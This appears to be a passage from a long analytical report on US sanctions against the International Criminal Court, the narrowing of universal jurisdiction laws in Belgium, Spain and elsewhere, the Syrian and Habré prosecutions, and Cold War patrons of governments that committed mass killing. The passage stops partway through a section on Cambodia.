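The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the sanctions list. Americans who hold a listed person's property must freeze it, and Americans may not do business with that person without a licence. The maximum penalty for violations is 20 years in prison, according to DAWN (2026), an American human rights group that is suing over the sanctions. When the first four judges were listed, OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025) gave people about a month to end their dealings with them. Anyone who owed a judge money could pay it only into a blocked account in the United States.

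A Dutch bank doesn't have to obey American law in the same way, but it has good reasons to do so anyway. Its dollar payments pass through American banks, and it probably runs American software. The order also allows Washington to list anyone who gives material support to a listed person. Dropping one customer is cheaper than taking these risks. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge listed in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a French hotel. The Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Insurers face a similar problem because they may be unable to pay a claim if an American reinsurer carries part of the risk.

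With the court itself on the sanctions list, every supplier has to weigh the risk of working with it, including the banks that handle salaries and the companies that store evidence. The court has its own bank accounts and contracts in Europe, so it could survive the loss of its American suppliers if the European ones stayed. But The Week's *ICC under attack* cites a Human Rights Watch warning that sanctions could scare off banks and companies outside the United States.

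The listing of 9 October took effect immediately, but the same day OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) announced four licences that postpone most of the damage. For 180 days, the main licence allows transactions needed to keep the court running. The others cover information technology, the staff pension plan and the court's detainees, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) explains that companies have until 7 April 2027 either to carry on working for the court under the main licence or to end that work. The State Department said the delay was meant to give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, so it also sets those states a deadline.

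### The American demands and the argument from consent

The United States wants the court to try only nationals of its member states, as van den Berg reported in November. The United States especially objects to prosecutions of serving heads of state and government. If the members limited the court to trying their own nationals, it would lose its basis for the cases against Netanyahu, Vladimir Putin and Min Aung Hlaing of Myanmar. The limit would also protect Russian commanders in Ukraine and American commanders anywhere.

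The ICC's members could not make the amendment by April even if they wanted to. Two-thirds of them would have to adopt it and seven-eighths would have to ratify it, and it would take effect a year after that. National parliaments can move faster, as Belgium's and Spain's did when they narrowed their universal jurisdiction laws under foreign pressure. Instead of amending the treaty, the ICC's members could issue a declaration on how to interpret it, as they did for aggression in 2017, but the judges might not follow it.

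The demands rest on an objection about consent. Jessup (2026), in *Protection Through Objection to ICC Jurisdiction*, traces this objection to the negotiations over the Rome Statute, which long predate the Trump administration. Marc Weller accepts in EJIL: Talk! that it draws on the need for a state's consent, a core principle of international law that also limits the ICJ. Washington applies the same principle to a state's nationals.

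The court's defenders reply that its members are only passing on their own power over crimes on their soil. States also have universal jurisdiction over atrocity crimes, and Weller argues that they should be able to pool the powers each of them holds and assign them to an international court. The Nuremberg judges reasoned the same way about their tribunal, which the United States had helped create. They wrote that the four powers had "done together what any one of them might have done singly".

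In the Myanmar case, the ICC's judges also compared the court to the United Nations and held that its 120 founding states could create an institution whose legal standing even non-members must recognise. Weller finds this claim "somewhat daring". The court doesn't need it to try an American for a crime in a member country, because the jurisdiction its members have pooled is enough.

A better version of the American argument is that trying a soldier for carrying out orders, unlike an ordinary murder case, puts the government's policy on trial. But a trial in the courts of the country where the soldier served would do the same. The United States negotiates agreements with the countries that host its troops because those countries would otherwise have jurisdiction over them. In Harvard Law School's *U.S. sanctions against the International Criminal Court*, Alex Whiting, a Harvard law professor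 who used to work for the ICC's prosecutor, calls the American position neither novel nor compelling.

Rubio has also exaggerated the danger. He says the court threatens Americans who carry out immigration policy or attack suspected drug boats in international waters, as DW reported. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department, replies in CFR's *The ICC Has Real Flaws* that the court would have no jurisdiction over those attacks on the high seas. He is right, except for any boat registered in a member state, which the Rome Statute treats like that state's territory. Dannenbaum and Lieblich (2026), in *In Context*, disputed other claims in the article Rubio wrote to launch his campaign. The American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 creates a more realistic risk of prosecution, because it took place in a member country.

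### Lawsuits, a European shield and a contact group

Opponents of the sanctions have sued in American courts. In 2021 and again in 2025, federal judges stopped the government from enforcing the sanctions against particular Americans who wanted to advise the International Criminal Court, because enforcement probably violated their freedom of speech. Those rulings did not protect the court's own staff. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports that the group and three other organisations filed a new case on 11 August 2026. Three of the sanctioned judges are also suing to overturn their listings and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. They may find it harder to win than the American plaintiffs did, since foreigners abroad can rarely rely on the US Constitution.

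European supporters of the court want the European Commission to use the EU's blocking statute, a regulation that forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists. Opinio Juris' *The Power and Responsibility of the EU to Protect the ICC* (2025) explains that the statute also keeps foreign judgments based on those laws from taking effect in the EU and lets companies claim compensation for losses. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission in November to act before the American licence expires. When the Commission added American sanctions on Iran to the statute in 2018, the change took about two months to take effect, so a decision after early February might come too late.

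The Iranian case also gives reason for doubt, because large European companies left Iran despite the statute. They feared losing access to the American market more than a penalty in Europe. An Opinio Juris contributor concedes that the statute may not be the best tool. It could still help the court more than it helped Iran, because a bank that wants to keep the court as a customer could point to a legal duty to do so, though Washington could still punish the bank.

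The court's members became more reluctant to confront the United States as its sanctions expanded. When the United States sanctioned four judges in June 2025, the presidency of the Assembly of States Parties (2025), the members' governing body, "firmly and unequivocally" rejected the sanctions. After the United States sanctioned the whole court, the Assembly's executive committee said it "regrets" the measure. The Assembly moved its 2026 meeting from New York to The Hague and shortened it from 11 days to 8 because court officials were under sanctions and many activists and some delegates could not be sure of entering the United States, according to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026).

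Five days before the meeting, the legal scholar Mark Kersten warned in Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026) that governments seemed to be preparing to change the Rome Statute for Trump. Instead, on 7 December all 125 members approved a resolution that set up a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands, to negotiate with non-members. The group's first priority is to get the sanctions lifted. The members did not adopt the American demands to limit the court's powers, van den Berg reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). But several diplomats had privately told her that the rules on prosecuting the serving leaders of non-members could be "clarified". The members have put off that decision until talks that will take place as the April deadline approaches.

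### Russia's criminal cases

In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Putin and his children's rights commissioner over the alleged deportation of Ukrainian children. Russia says that it evacuated the children for their safety, that the court has no power over a non-member, and that Putin has immunity. Within days Russian investigators opened a criminal case against the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and three judges, accusing them of prosecuting an innocent person and of preparing an attack on a foreign state's representative. They later added more judges to the case. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight judges in their absence and sentenced Khan to 15 years in prison.

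Akane helped issue the warrant for Putin and was one of the eight. Eight months later the United States put her on its own list, which affects her daily life far more. A Russian conviction makes it dangerous for her to visit Russia or a country that might extradite her there, but no bank in The Hague will close her account because of it. Unlike Russia, the United States can make companies in other countries enforce its measures, because so many of them depend on its currency and technology.

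### Governments that leave

On 13 July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign aimed at the court's member states as well as its staff. Just Security's *The State Department's Campaign Against the ICC Rests on a Misunderstanding* says the campaign included pressure to withdraw from the Rome Statute and "increased scrutiny" of countries that rely on American security assistance. Washington had returned to its method of 2002, but now it wanted governments to leave the court.

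Two weeks later Chad and Venezuela said they would leave, and both accused the court of bias. In Justice in Conflict's *Under pressure from Washington, states are withdrawing from the ICC* (2026), Kersten argues that the real cause was American pressure. He describes the Venezuelan government as in many respects a client of Washington since Maduro's capture. Venezuela also had its own motive, since the court was investigating its officials for alleged crimes against humanity. Chad was not under investigation, so American pressure is a more convincing explanation there. Its departure could hurt the court badly, because investigators have used Chad as their main base for collecting evidence about Darfur, from which almost 900,000 people have fled to Chad since 2023.

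Nauru and Tajikistan followed. Tajikistan hosts a Russian military base and had received Putin in October 2025 without arresting him, so it may have wanted to please Moscow as much as Washington.

Other withdrawals had nothing to do with Rubio's campaign:

- **Burundi** left in 2017, calling the court a tool for removing African governments. The judges had authorised an investigation of its security forces two days before it left.
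- **The Philippines** left in 2019 after the prosecutor began examining Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. Duterte accused her and UN officials of attacking him unfairly.
- **Hungary** announced in April 2025 that it would leave, while Netanyahu was visiting Budapest. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said the court had become political.
- **Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger**, whose military governments are close to Russia, announced their departure together in September 2025. They called the court an instrument of neo-colonial repression.

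Nearly all these governments complained of bias, but most were also protecting themselves or an ally from a case. The complaint is fair, since the first people the court tried were all African, though it is a weaker reason for leaving when the departing government is itself under investigation.

### Has pressure changed the court's decisions?

Ekwere's *U.S. Sanctions Against the ICC* cites officials who reported in February 2026 that sanctions had cut off financial services and complicated the International Criminal Court's daily work. But JURIST's *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025) overstated the disruption when it relayed reports that the work was "grinding to a halt". Since Trump's 2025 sanctions order, the court has taken custody of Duterte, convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman over Darfur and received its first Libyan suspect.

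The court has also repeatedly done what the pressure was meant to prevent. Bensouda opened the investigation into crimes in the Palestinian territories in March 2021, while still under American sanctions. In April 2024 twelve Republican senators wrote to Khan, "Target Israel and we will target you." He requested the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant the next month. In December 2025 judges rejected Israel's appeal, knowing that the United States had already punished colleagues for similar rulings. Despite Russia's charges, the court issued warrants for four more senior Russian officials and commanders in 2024.

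The best evidence on the other side comes from the court's handling of Afghanistan. In April 2019, a week after news broke that the United States had revoked Bensouda's visa, a panel of judges refused to let her open an investigation there. They thought it had little chance of success, partly because governments were unlikely to cooperate. Appeals judges overruled them in 2020, but the next year Khan set aside the allegations against Americans, citing limited resources and the gravity of crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State. The 2019 ruling and Khan's decision gave Washington what it wanted, but there were other plausible reasons for each, and Khan's decision came five months after Biden had lifted the sanctions.

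Pressure could affect prosecutors without anyone outside the court noticing, because a prosecutor can decide not to request a warrant, whereas a judge has to rule on a request once it is made, usually with written reasons. In 2025 Middle East Eye reported that the prosecutor's office had prepared requests for warrants against two Israeli ministers, Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich, and had held them back partly for fear of sanctions. Prosecutors usually file such requests in secret, so outsiders cannot easily check the report.

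Just Security's *Why the Trump Administration is Pushing States to Quit the ICC* points out that Washington first demanded that the judges and the prosecutor drop particular cases. Rubio's later attempt to take the whole court apart suggests that Washington was not getting enough of what it wanted, since he would have had little reason to try this if they had dropped the cases.

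## Universal jurisdiction and its retreat

Even if American pressure broke up the ICC, national courts could still use universal jurisdiction to try foreigners for torture and atrocity crimes committed abroad. States have claimed this power over pirates for centuries. The 1984 Convention against Torture and the 1949 Geneva Conventions extend it to torture and serious war crimes, respectively, by obliging members to prosecute suspects found on their territory or send them to a country that will. States rely mainly on customary law, the general practice that they accept as binding, to prosecute genocide and crimes against humanity committed abroad.

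No government can veto universal jurisdiction cases or end them all by sanctioning one institution. A government that wants to protect a suspect has to persuade each country separately, and that country can narrow its law in three ways. It can let only a prosecutor who answers to a minister open a case, instead of allowing victims to go straight to a judge. It can require a link to the country, such as the suspect's presence or residence there. It can also recognise immunities for foreign officials.

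### Pinochet in London

Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990. His forces killed about 3,000 people, many of whom disappeared, and tortured tens of thousands. In the autumn of 1998 he was in London for back surgery when Baltasar Garzón, an investigating judge in Madrid, issued a warrant for his arrest. British police arrested him on the night of 16 October. Langer (2011), in *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction*, recounts that Amnesty International had tried to have Pinochet arrested on two earlier visits. The first time a magistrate refused, and the second time the attorney general ordered a police inquiry, which gave Pinochet time to leave. An extradition request did not need the attorney general's consent, and the police apparently told the home secretary, Jack Straw, only after the arrest.

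The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, first ruled against Pinochet by three votes to two. It set that ruling aside because one judge had not disclosed his links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. In March 1999 seven judges ruled by six to one that Britain could extradite him to Spain, but only for torture committed after 8 December 1988, when Britain's ratification of the torture convention took effect. The convention defines torture as an act that officials commit or approve, so the judges reasoned that nobody could be convicted under it if former officials were immune for official acts. The cutoff date excluded the worst years of the dictatorship, and several judges said a serving head of state would have been immune.

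Straw released Pinochet in March 2000, after British doctors found him unfit for trial. Langer cites journalists who reported that Chile, Spain and the United Kingdom had agreed on this the previous summer. Chilean judges later charged him, but he died in 2006 before any verdict.

### The ICJ protects ministers in office

In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that had allegedly incited racial violence. Congo sued Belgium at the ICJ. In February 2002, in the *Arrest Warrant* case, the court held by 13 votes to 3 that merely issuing the warrant had violated Yerodia's personal immunity, and by 10 votes to 6 it ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant. The court reasoned that a foreign minister has to travel and negotiate, and that fear of arrest would interfere with this work. It found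 no exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity. It did not decide whether Belgium could claim universal jurisdiction.

The ICJ insisted that immunity did not mean impunity. A minister's own country could try him or waive his immunity, and an international court with jurisdiction could try him. Foreign courts could try him once he had left office, but only for what he had done before or after his term, or during it in a private capacity. Read literally, this limit would protect a former minister who had ordered a massacre while in office, since giving orders is official business, and it is hard to reconcile with the Pinochet ruling. The immunity of serving ministers is easier to defend, because governments at war need someone who can travel to peace talks, but it also gives a guilty leader a reason to stay in office.

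### Belgium and the NATO headquarters

Belgium's law was the broadest in Europe. A 1993 act covered war crimes committed by anyone anywhere. In 1999 parliament unanimously added genocide and crimes against humanity, and abolished immunity. Victims could take a complaint straight to an investigating judge. In June 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans over the genocide, in a trial that the Rwandan government supported.

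Ten days later, 23 people filed a complaint against Israel's prime minister, Ariel Sharon. He had been defence minister in 1982, when a Lebanese militia allied with Israel massacred Palestinians in the Beirut refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. An Israeli commission had found him indirectly responsible. In February 2003 Belgium's highest court held that Sharon was immune while in office, but that judges could investigate such crimes even if the suspects were outside Belgium. Israel withdrew its ambassador for more than three months.

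The next complaint, in March 2003, named the elder President George Bush, Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and General Norman Schwarzkopf. It concerned the 1991 bombing of a Baghdad shelter, which killed 403 people. Powell, by then secretary of state, warned Belgium that it was risking its status as host of NATO's headquarters. In April parliament restored immunity and let the government pass cases to the suspect's own country. In May lawyers filed a complaint against Tommy Franks, the American general commanding the invasion of Iraq. Within a week the government used its new power to pass the case to the United States, but the complainants appealed.

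On 12 June the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said in Brussels that the United States would not pay for a new NATO headquarters there while the law stood, and might stop its officials from attending meetings in Belgium. Within days the prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, agreed to change the law again, and parliament repealed it in August. From then on, only the federal prosecutor could open a case with no Belgian victims, and the suspect had to be a Belgian citizen or resident. In September the highest court closed the Sharon and Bush cases. Prosecutors continued with cases against Rwandans. In 2005 a jury convicted two businessmen who lived in Belgium, and in 2007 another convicted an army major.

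### Spain narrows its law twice

Spain's 1985 universal jurisdiction law let any Spanish citizen bring a prosecution, even if the case had no link to Spain. It led to one completed trial, of the Argentine navy captain Adolfo Scilingo. He had told a journalist how the navy threw drugged prisoners out of aircraft, and then flew to Spain for a television interview. Argentina objected at first but supported the prosecution by the time the trial opened.

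Three other sets of cases caused trouble in the first half of 2009:

- In January a judge opened an investigation of seven Israelis over a bomb that killed a Hamas commander and civilians in Gaza in 2002. Israel complained, and within two days the press reported that the justice ministry was considering limits on the law.
- In March campaigners accused six Bush administration officials of providing the legal basis for torture at Guantánamo. An American diplomat met the chief prosecutor at the court, and prosecutors then asked for the case to be dismissed. In April Garzón opened a separate investigation into the prison.
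- In May a judge asked China to let him question ministers over killings in Tibet. The Chinese embassy demanded "immediate and effective measures" to end the case.

Later that May the two main parties agreed to change the law, and the lower house approved the bill by 329 votes to 9. From November 2009 a case needed a suspect in Spain, a Spanish victim or some other relevant link to Spain. In February 2010 the judge dropped the case against the Chinese ministers because it had no such link. An older case over Tibet, against China's former president Jiang Zemin and others, survived longer because one complainant was a Spanish citizen. Spanish judges ordered Jiang's arrest. In March 2014 parliament passed a much stricter law, which generally required suspects in atrocity cases to be Spanish or live in Spain. The cases against Chinese officials ended in 2015 after persistent pressure from Beijing,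 according to Ethics & International Affairs (2017).

The evidence that foreign pressure caused the retreat is stronger for Belgium, where Rumsfeld said publicly what the country would lose if it kept its law. For Spain the evidence is mostly timing, though the timing in both 2009 and 2014 is hard to explain as coincidence.

### The United Kingdom and Germany

In England only the attorney general could allow a trial under universal jurisdiction, but anyone could ask a magistrate for an arrest warrant. In September 2005 the Israeli general Doron Almog landed in London and learned of a warrant for his arrest. The police did not board his plane, and he flew home without leaving it. In December 2009 a court issued a warrant for Tzipi Livni, who had been Israel's foreign minister during the war in Gaza the previous winter. Israel called that war self-defence against rocket fire. The court withdrew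 the warrant when it found that she was not in the country. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, promised to change the procedure, and the next government did. Since September 2011 a private applicant has needed the consent of the director of public prosecutions. *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer and Eason, 2019) recounts that British officials also gave Livni temporary immunity as a member of a "special mission" when she planned a visit in 2014.

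Germany's government had kept control over universal jurisdiction cases from the start, so it did not need to retreat. Its 2002 code covers crimes with no link to Germany, but only the federal prosecutor, who answers to the justice minister, can open a case, and victims cannot challenge a refusal in court. In November 2004 American lawyers and four Iraqis filed a complaint against Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The prosecutor dismissed it the following February, two days before Rumsfeld was expected to arrive for a security conference in Munich, on the grounds that nothing suggested the United States would fail to investigate. Lawyers tried again in 2006, after Rumsfeld had resigned. The prosecutor refused again, saying that Rumsfeld was not in Germany and that an investigation would be futile without help from Washington or Baghdad.

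Rumsfeld visited France in 2007, so prosecutors there could not dismiss a complaint against him on the ground that he was absent. The Paris prosecutor instead dismissed it after the foreign ministry advised that Rumsfeld kept his immunity for official acts. The House of Lords had rejected that argument for torture in 1999.

### Who goes on trial

Máximo Langer, a law professor, searched for every complaint based on universal jurisdiction since Israel tried the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in 1961. By June 2010 he had counted 1,051 people accused, of whom 32 had been tried.

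| Accused | Complaints | Tried |
|---|---|---|
| Nazis and collaborators | 359 | 5 |
| Former Yugoslavs | 185 | 8 |
| Argentines | 121 | 1 |
| Rwandans | 87 | 11 |
| Americans | 55 | 0 |
| Chinese | 44 | 0 |
| Israelis | 44 | 0 |
| Afghans | 4 | 4 |
| Russians | 3 | 0 |
| British and French | 4 | 0 |
| All others | 145 | 3 |

Nationals of the Security Council's five permanent members and Israel account for 150 complaints and no trials. At the average rate of 3 per cent, there would have been four or five trials. This comparison is rough because complaints differ greatly in quality, and Langer also examines other explanations. Weak evidence does not explain the pattern, because prosecutors tried Nazis in the 1980s and 1990s for crimes four or five decades old. Nor did states focus on crimes that nobody else was trying, since they tried Rwandans and Yugoslavs when international tribunals already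 existed for both. The suspect's absence explains why some cases never reached trial, but Rumsfeld was not tried even though he visited Paris. To avoid such cases, governments often introduced the requirement that suspects be present.

Langer argues that politicians weigh the approval of human rights groups and voters against how the suspect's government could retaliate, and so allow trials only of "low-cost" defendants. He decides who counts as low-cost partly by whether the home state protested, which makes the theory easy to fit to any trial that took place. His comparison of five countries is a better test. In Germany, where ministers had the most control over cases, courts opened them only against people whom no powerful state defended. Judges in Belgium and Spain, where ministers had the least control, opened cases against Americans, Chinese and Israelis, and parliaments then changed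 the law.

Wolfgang Kaleck, the German lawyer who worked on the Rumsfeld complaints, similarly concluded from experience that charges mostly fall on ordinary soldiers, powerless former generals and leaders who can face trial "at low political cost".

### More trials, especially over Syria

The number of trials worldwide rose despite the retreats in Belgium and Spain. Langer and Eason counted 8 completed trials in the decade to 1997, 18 in the next and 34 in the decade to 2017. Many states had passed new laws after joining the ICC, and some had set up specialist police and prosecution units. Witnesses and suspects had also arrived in these countries among refugees. Almost everyone tried in recent years already lived in the country that tried them. Langer calls this the "no safe haven" approach, in which a state refuses to shelter criminals but does not pursue them abroad. Kontorovich, in *The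 Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, goes further and argues that states use the doctrine to protect their own domestic interests.

Africans made up 46 per cent of all those tried by 2017, Europeans 26 per cent and people from the Middle East 18 per cent. *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* (2026) warns that the absence of Western defendants encourages accusations of neocolonialism. Defendants come from a wider mix of countries than at the ICC, but the accusation carries weight as long as prosecutors never charge anyone from their own country's main allies.

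The latest edition of TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), by a Geneva group that works with victims, covers 86 cases in 20 countries, with 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025. FIDH's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), a partner's announcement of the same report, gives 91 cases. Only the number of countries rose from the previous edition, from 16 to 20, although both sources describe the figures as rising every year. The previous edition had 95 cases, according to FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025), and ECCHR's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2025* (2025) gives 36 new cases and 27 convictions for 2024. The reviews also include cases based on the nationality of the suspect or victim, so their totals are not comparable with Langer's.

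Syria has produced many of these cases. Government forces had apparently committed the most crimes, but at first courts mostly tried members of armed groups, because fewer officials had fled to Europe. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz, Germany, became the first anywhere to convict a senior official of Bashar al-Assad's government for state torture. It sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former colonel in Syrian intelligence, to life in prison for crimes against humanity. He had run interrogations at a Damascus prison where guards tortured at least 4,000 people, and the court held him responsible for 27 murders. But Raslan had defected in 2012 and later received asylum in Germany, so neither Syria nor Russia had any reason to protect him.

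### The French warrants for Assad

In November 2023 French investigating judges issued a warrant for Assad himself, who was still president, over sarin attacks near Damascus in August 2013 that killed more than 1,000 people. Syria denied responsibility. The judges acted against the advice of France's anti-terrorism prosecutor, according to Open Society Justice Initiative (2025). In June 2024 a Paris appeal court upheld the warrant, reasoning that gassing one's own population is not a normal function of a head of state. However, personal immunity protects a sitting head of state whether or not the acts in question are official functions.

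Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Moscow. On 25 July 2025 France's highest court annulled the warrant. The Court of Cassation (2025) held that judges must assess immunity as it stood on the day they issued the warrant, when Assad was still in office. It also rejected a compromise from its chief prosecutor, who argued that Assad had no immunity because France had stopped recognising him as Syria's legitimate leader. The court was wise to reject this argument, because otherwise any government could remove a foreign leader's immunity simply by withdrawing recognition.

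The court's rapporteur had found no foreign supreme court that limited personal immunity for such crimes, apart from those of the Second World War. Opinio Juris' *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity* (2025) objects that the judges never explained why they ignored the wartime evidence. On the same day, the judges ruled in another Syrian case that functional immunity does not cover atrocity crimes, so former officials can face trial in France. Physicians for Human Rights (2025) called for a new warrant because Assad was no longer president, and French judges issued one within days. They already had uncontested warrants for his brother Maher and two other senior officials. Russia, which had helped keep Assad in power, has given him asylum, so the new warrant has not brought him closer to trial.

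### Suspects whose governments still want them back

In 2022 a Swedish court sentenced Hamid Nouri, a former Iranian prison official, to life in prison for his part in the mass execution of political prisoners in 1988. Police had arrested him at Stockholm airport. Iran called the trial illegal, and in June 2024 it freed two Swedes it was holding in exchange for Nouri. The case counts against Langer's prediction, because Sweden tried a man whose government strongly defended him. But Iran prevailed at the last of the six steps, when Sweden stopped enforcing the sentence.

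A Finnish court sentenced a Russian, Voislav Torden, to life in March 2025 for war crimes in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* reports that Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, called it the first conviction of its kind. The case shows that nationals of a permanent member of the UN Security Council are not completely out of reach. But Torden was a commander in a far-right paramilitary group, not a Russian general, and his comrades complained in 2023 that Moscow was doing too little to free him. Finland also had less to lose by prosecuting him, because its relations with Russia were already very bad.

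Israelis have remained much safer from prosecution. In January 2025, a Brazilian judge ordered police to investigate a visiting Israeli soldier over demolitions in Gaza, and Israeli diplomats helped him leave Brazil. TRIAL International found that states had still not made Gaza a priority in 2025 or coordinated their work on it, although a few took first steps. Courts can now issue warrants for people with powerful protectors, as an Argentine judge did in February 2025 for Myanmar's ruler, Min Aung Hlaing, but they have hardly ever managed to arrest such people and keep them in prison.

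### Hissène Habré

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and a Chadian commission later estimated that his government had killed 40,000 people. The United States and France had armed him as an ally against Libya. When rebels advanced on his capital, France did not stop them, and he fled to Senegal.

Inspired by Pinochet's arrest, seven Chadians and a victims' association filed a complaint against Hissène Habré in Senegal in January 2000. That July a court there held that it had no jurisdiction over crimes committed in Chad. Victims turned to Belgium, where their case survived the 2003 repeal of the country's universal jurisdiction law because some of them were Belgian citizens and a judge had already begun investigating. Belgium asked for Habré's extradition in 2005. Senegal refused and passed the matter to the African Union, which told Senegal in 2006 to try him "on behalf of Africa".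 Senegal changed its law the next year but spent years negotiating over the cost. Belgium sued Senegal at the ICJ, which ruled in July 2012 that Senegal must prosecute or extradite him without further delay. By then Senegal also had a new president, Macky Sall, who wanted the trial.

A special court in Dakar, with judges from Senegal and Burkina Faso, sentenced Habré to life in May 2016 for crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture. Appeal judges upheld most of the verdict in 2017 and ordered him to pay victims about €123 million. Langer and Eason describe the case as the first completed universal jurisdiction trial outside Europe, Israel and the richer Commonwealth countries. The United States and France, which had once armed Habré, helped pay for the trial.

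## Cold War patrons and client governments that committed mass killing

Habré was one of many rulers whom Cold War governments armed while knowing, or having good reason to know, that the rulers' forces were killing civilians. Patrons supplied arms and money that kept a client's army fighting, and intelligence and training that helped it find its enemies. They gave clients diplomatic cover by voting in their favor at the UN or vouching for them in public. They also kept silent about what they knew, and in several of these cases officials wrote down that they had chosen to do so.

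Former officials often reply that they had less control over these governments than critics assume, and that pushing them too hard would have driven them to the other side. Researchers can check these claims against declassified files, though the files cover American decisions much better than Soviet or Chinese ones.

### Indonesia, 1965–66

On 1 October 1965 a group of Indonesian officers kidnapped and killed six generals. The army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, a few of whose leaders had taken part, and set out to destroy it. By March 1966 soldiers and allied militias had killed up to 500,000 people, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified U.S. Embassy Jakarta Files Detail Army Killings* (2017). Varagur's *Declassified files outline US support for 1965 Indonesia massacre* puts the toll at 500,000 to 1 million.

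American diplomats followed the killing closely. In late November the consulate in Surabaya reported "widespread slaughter" in East Java. Another cable that month relayed evidence that communists in Central Java had known nothing of the plot against the generals. In December the embassy estimated that 100,000 or more people had been killed. It had already told Washington that many provinces were executing prisoners to avoid feeding and housing them, apparently on General Suharto's orders in at least one region.

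In November the ambassador, Marshall Green, asked Washington to consider covert aid as a sign of support, and the army received money, communications equipment and arms. Robert Martens, who had worked at the embassy, confirmed in 1990 that he had also given the army lists naming thousands of communists, which he said he had compiled mainly from the communist press.

The argument about limited control is partly right here. The army began killing before the covert aid arrived and had its own reasons. Relations between the two countries had been collapsing for years, so Washington had little to withhold. But Washington voluntarily offered new help to an army it knew was carrying out mass executions.

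### East Pakistan, 1971

In 1970 Pakistan consisted of two territories more than 1,000 miles apart. That December the Awami League, a party from the east, won a majority in the national assembly. General Yahya Khan, the military ruler, postponed the assembly's meeting, and on 25 March 1971 his army attacked students, Hindus and Awami League supporters in the east.

Estimates of the death toll differ more than a hundredfold. Pakistan's official inquiry accepted army headquarters' figure of 26,000, even though, as Shobnam (2026) points out, it had just conceded that an accurate estimate was hardly possible. Bangladesh's first leader, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, claimed three million. Tufts University's *Bangladesh* gives an estimate of up to 500,000, based on a study of births and deaths among about 120,000 people in one rural area. That estimate includes deaths from hunger and disease, and applying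 the study's results to the whole country is risky because the army concentrated its massacres in particular places. About ten million people fled to India.

Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, used the phrase "selective genocide" in a cable three days after the attack began. On 6 April he forwarded his colleagues' protest against their government's silence, a message known as the Blood telegram. *The Tilt* (Gandhi, 2002), a collection of declassified files, links the telegram to Blood's later transfer out of Dacca. President Nixon wrote by hand on a policy paper dated 28 April: "To all hands. Don't squeeze Yahya at this time." Yahya was carrying messages between Washington and Beijing, and that July Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, used a visit to Pakistan as cover for a secret trip to China.

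Nixon can't claim that he had no control over Pakistan, because he chose not to try to exert any. At first he had a serious reason, since Yahya was carrying messages between Washington and Beijing. By August, though, Kissinger was meeting China's ambassador in Paris and no longer needed Yahya as a messenger. At one of those meetings, he said that Washington would not embarrass Pakistan in public. Kissinger still feared that abandoning Pakistan would make the United States look unreliable to Beijing.

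India had been training Bengali guerrillas, and it invaded East Pakistan on 22 November, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Pakistan attacked India on 3 December. Nixon and Kissinger then approved the transfer of American-built fighters from Jordan, although a White House aide had advised that it was illegal. China also armed Pakistan, and Kissinger encouraged it to threaten India militarily, but it did not. The Jordanian aircraft arrived three days before Pakistan's army surrendered, so they could have contributed little to the massacres, and the months of silence mattered more.

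India also had a protector, the Soviet Union, which on 4 December vetoed an American draft calling for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of both armies. The Daily Star's *Russia vetoes troop-pullback proposal* (1971) reported that eleven Council members, including China, voted for the draft. Moscow cast a second veto less than 24 hours later, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Security Council fails to agree on cease-fire*, and a third on 13 December. These vetoes probably saved lives, because a withdrawal would have left East Pakistan to the army that was killing its people, whereas India's victory on 16 December ended the campaign. But Moscow was acting to help an ally, not to enforce the Genocide Convention. It also claimed to have limited influence over India. When Kissinger wanted a public assurance that India would not attack West Pakistan, a Soviet diplomat replied that India "was not a client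 state", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

### Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, took power in April 1975, emptied the cities and killed a large part of the population through forced labor, starvation and execution. Estimates of how many had died by January 1979 range from about 1.5 million to 2.2 million, out of roughly 8 million people. The highest figure comes from demographers who advised the court that later tried the leaders.

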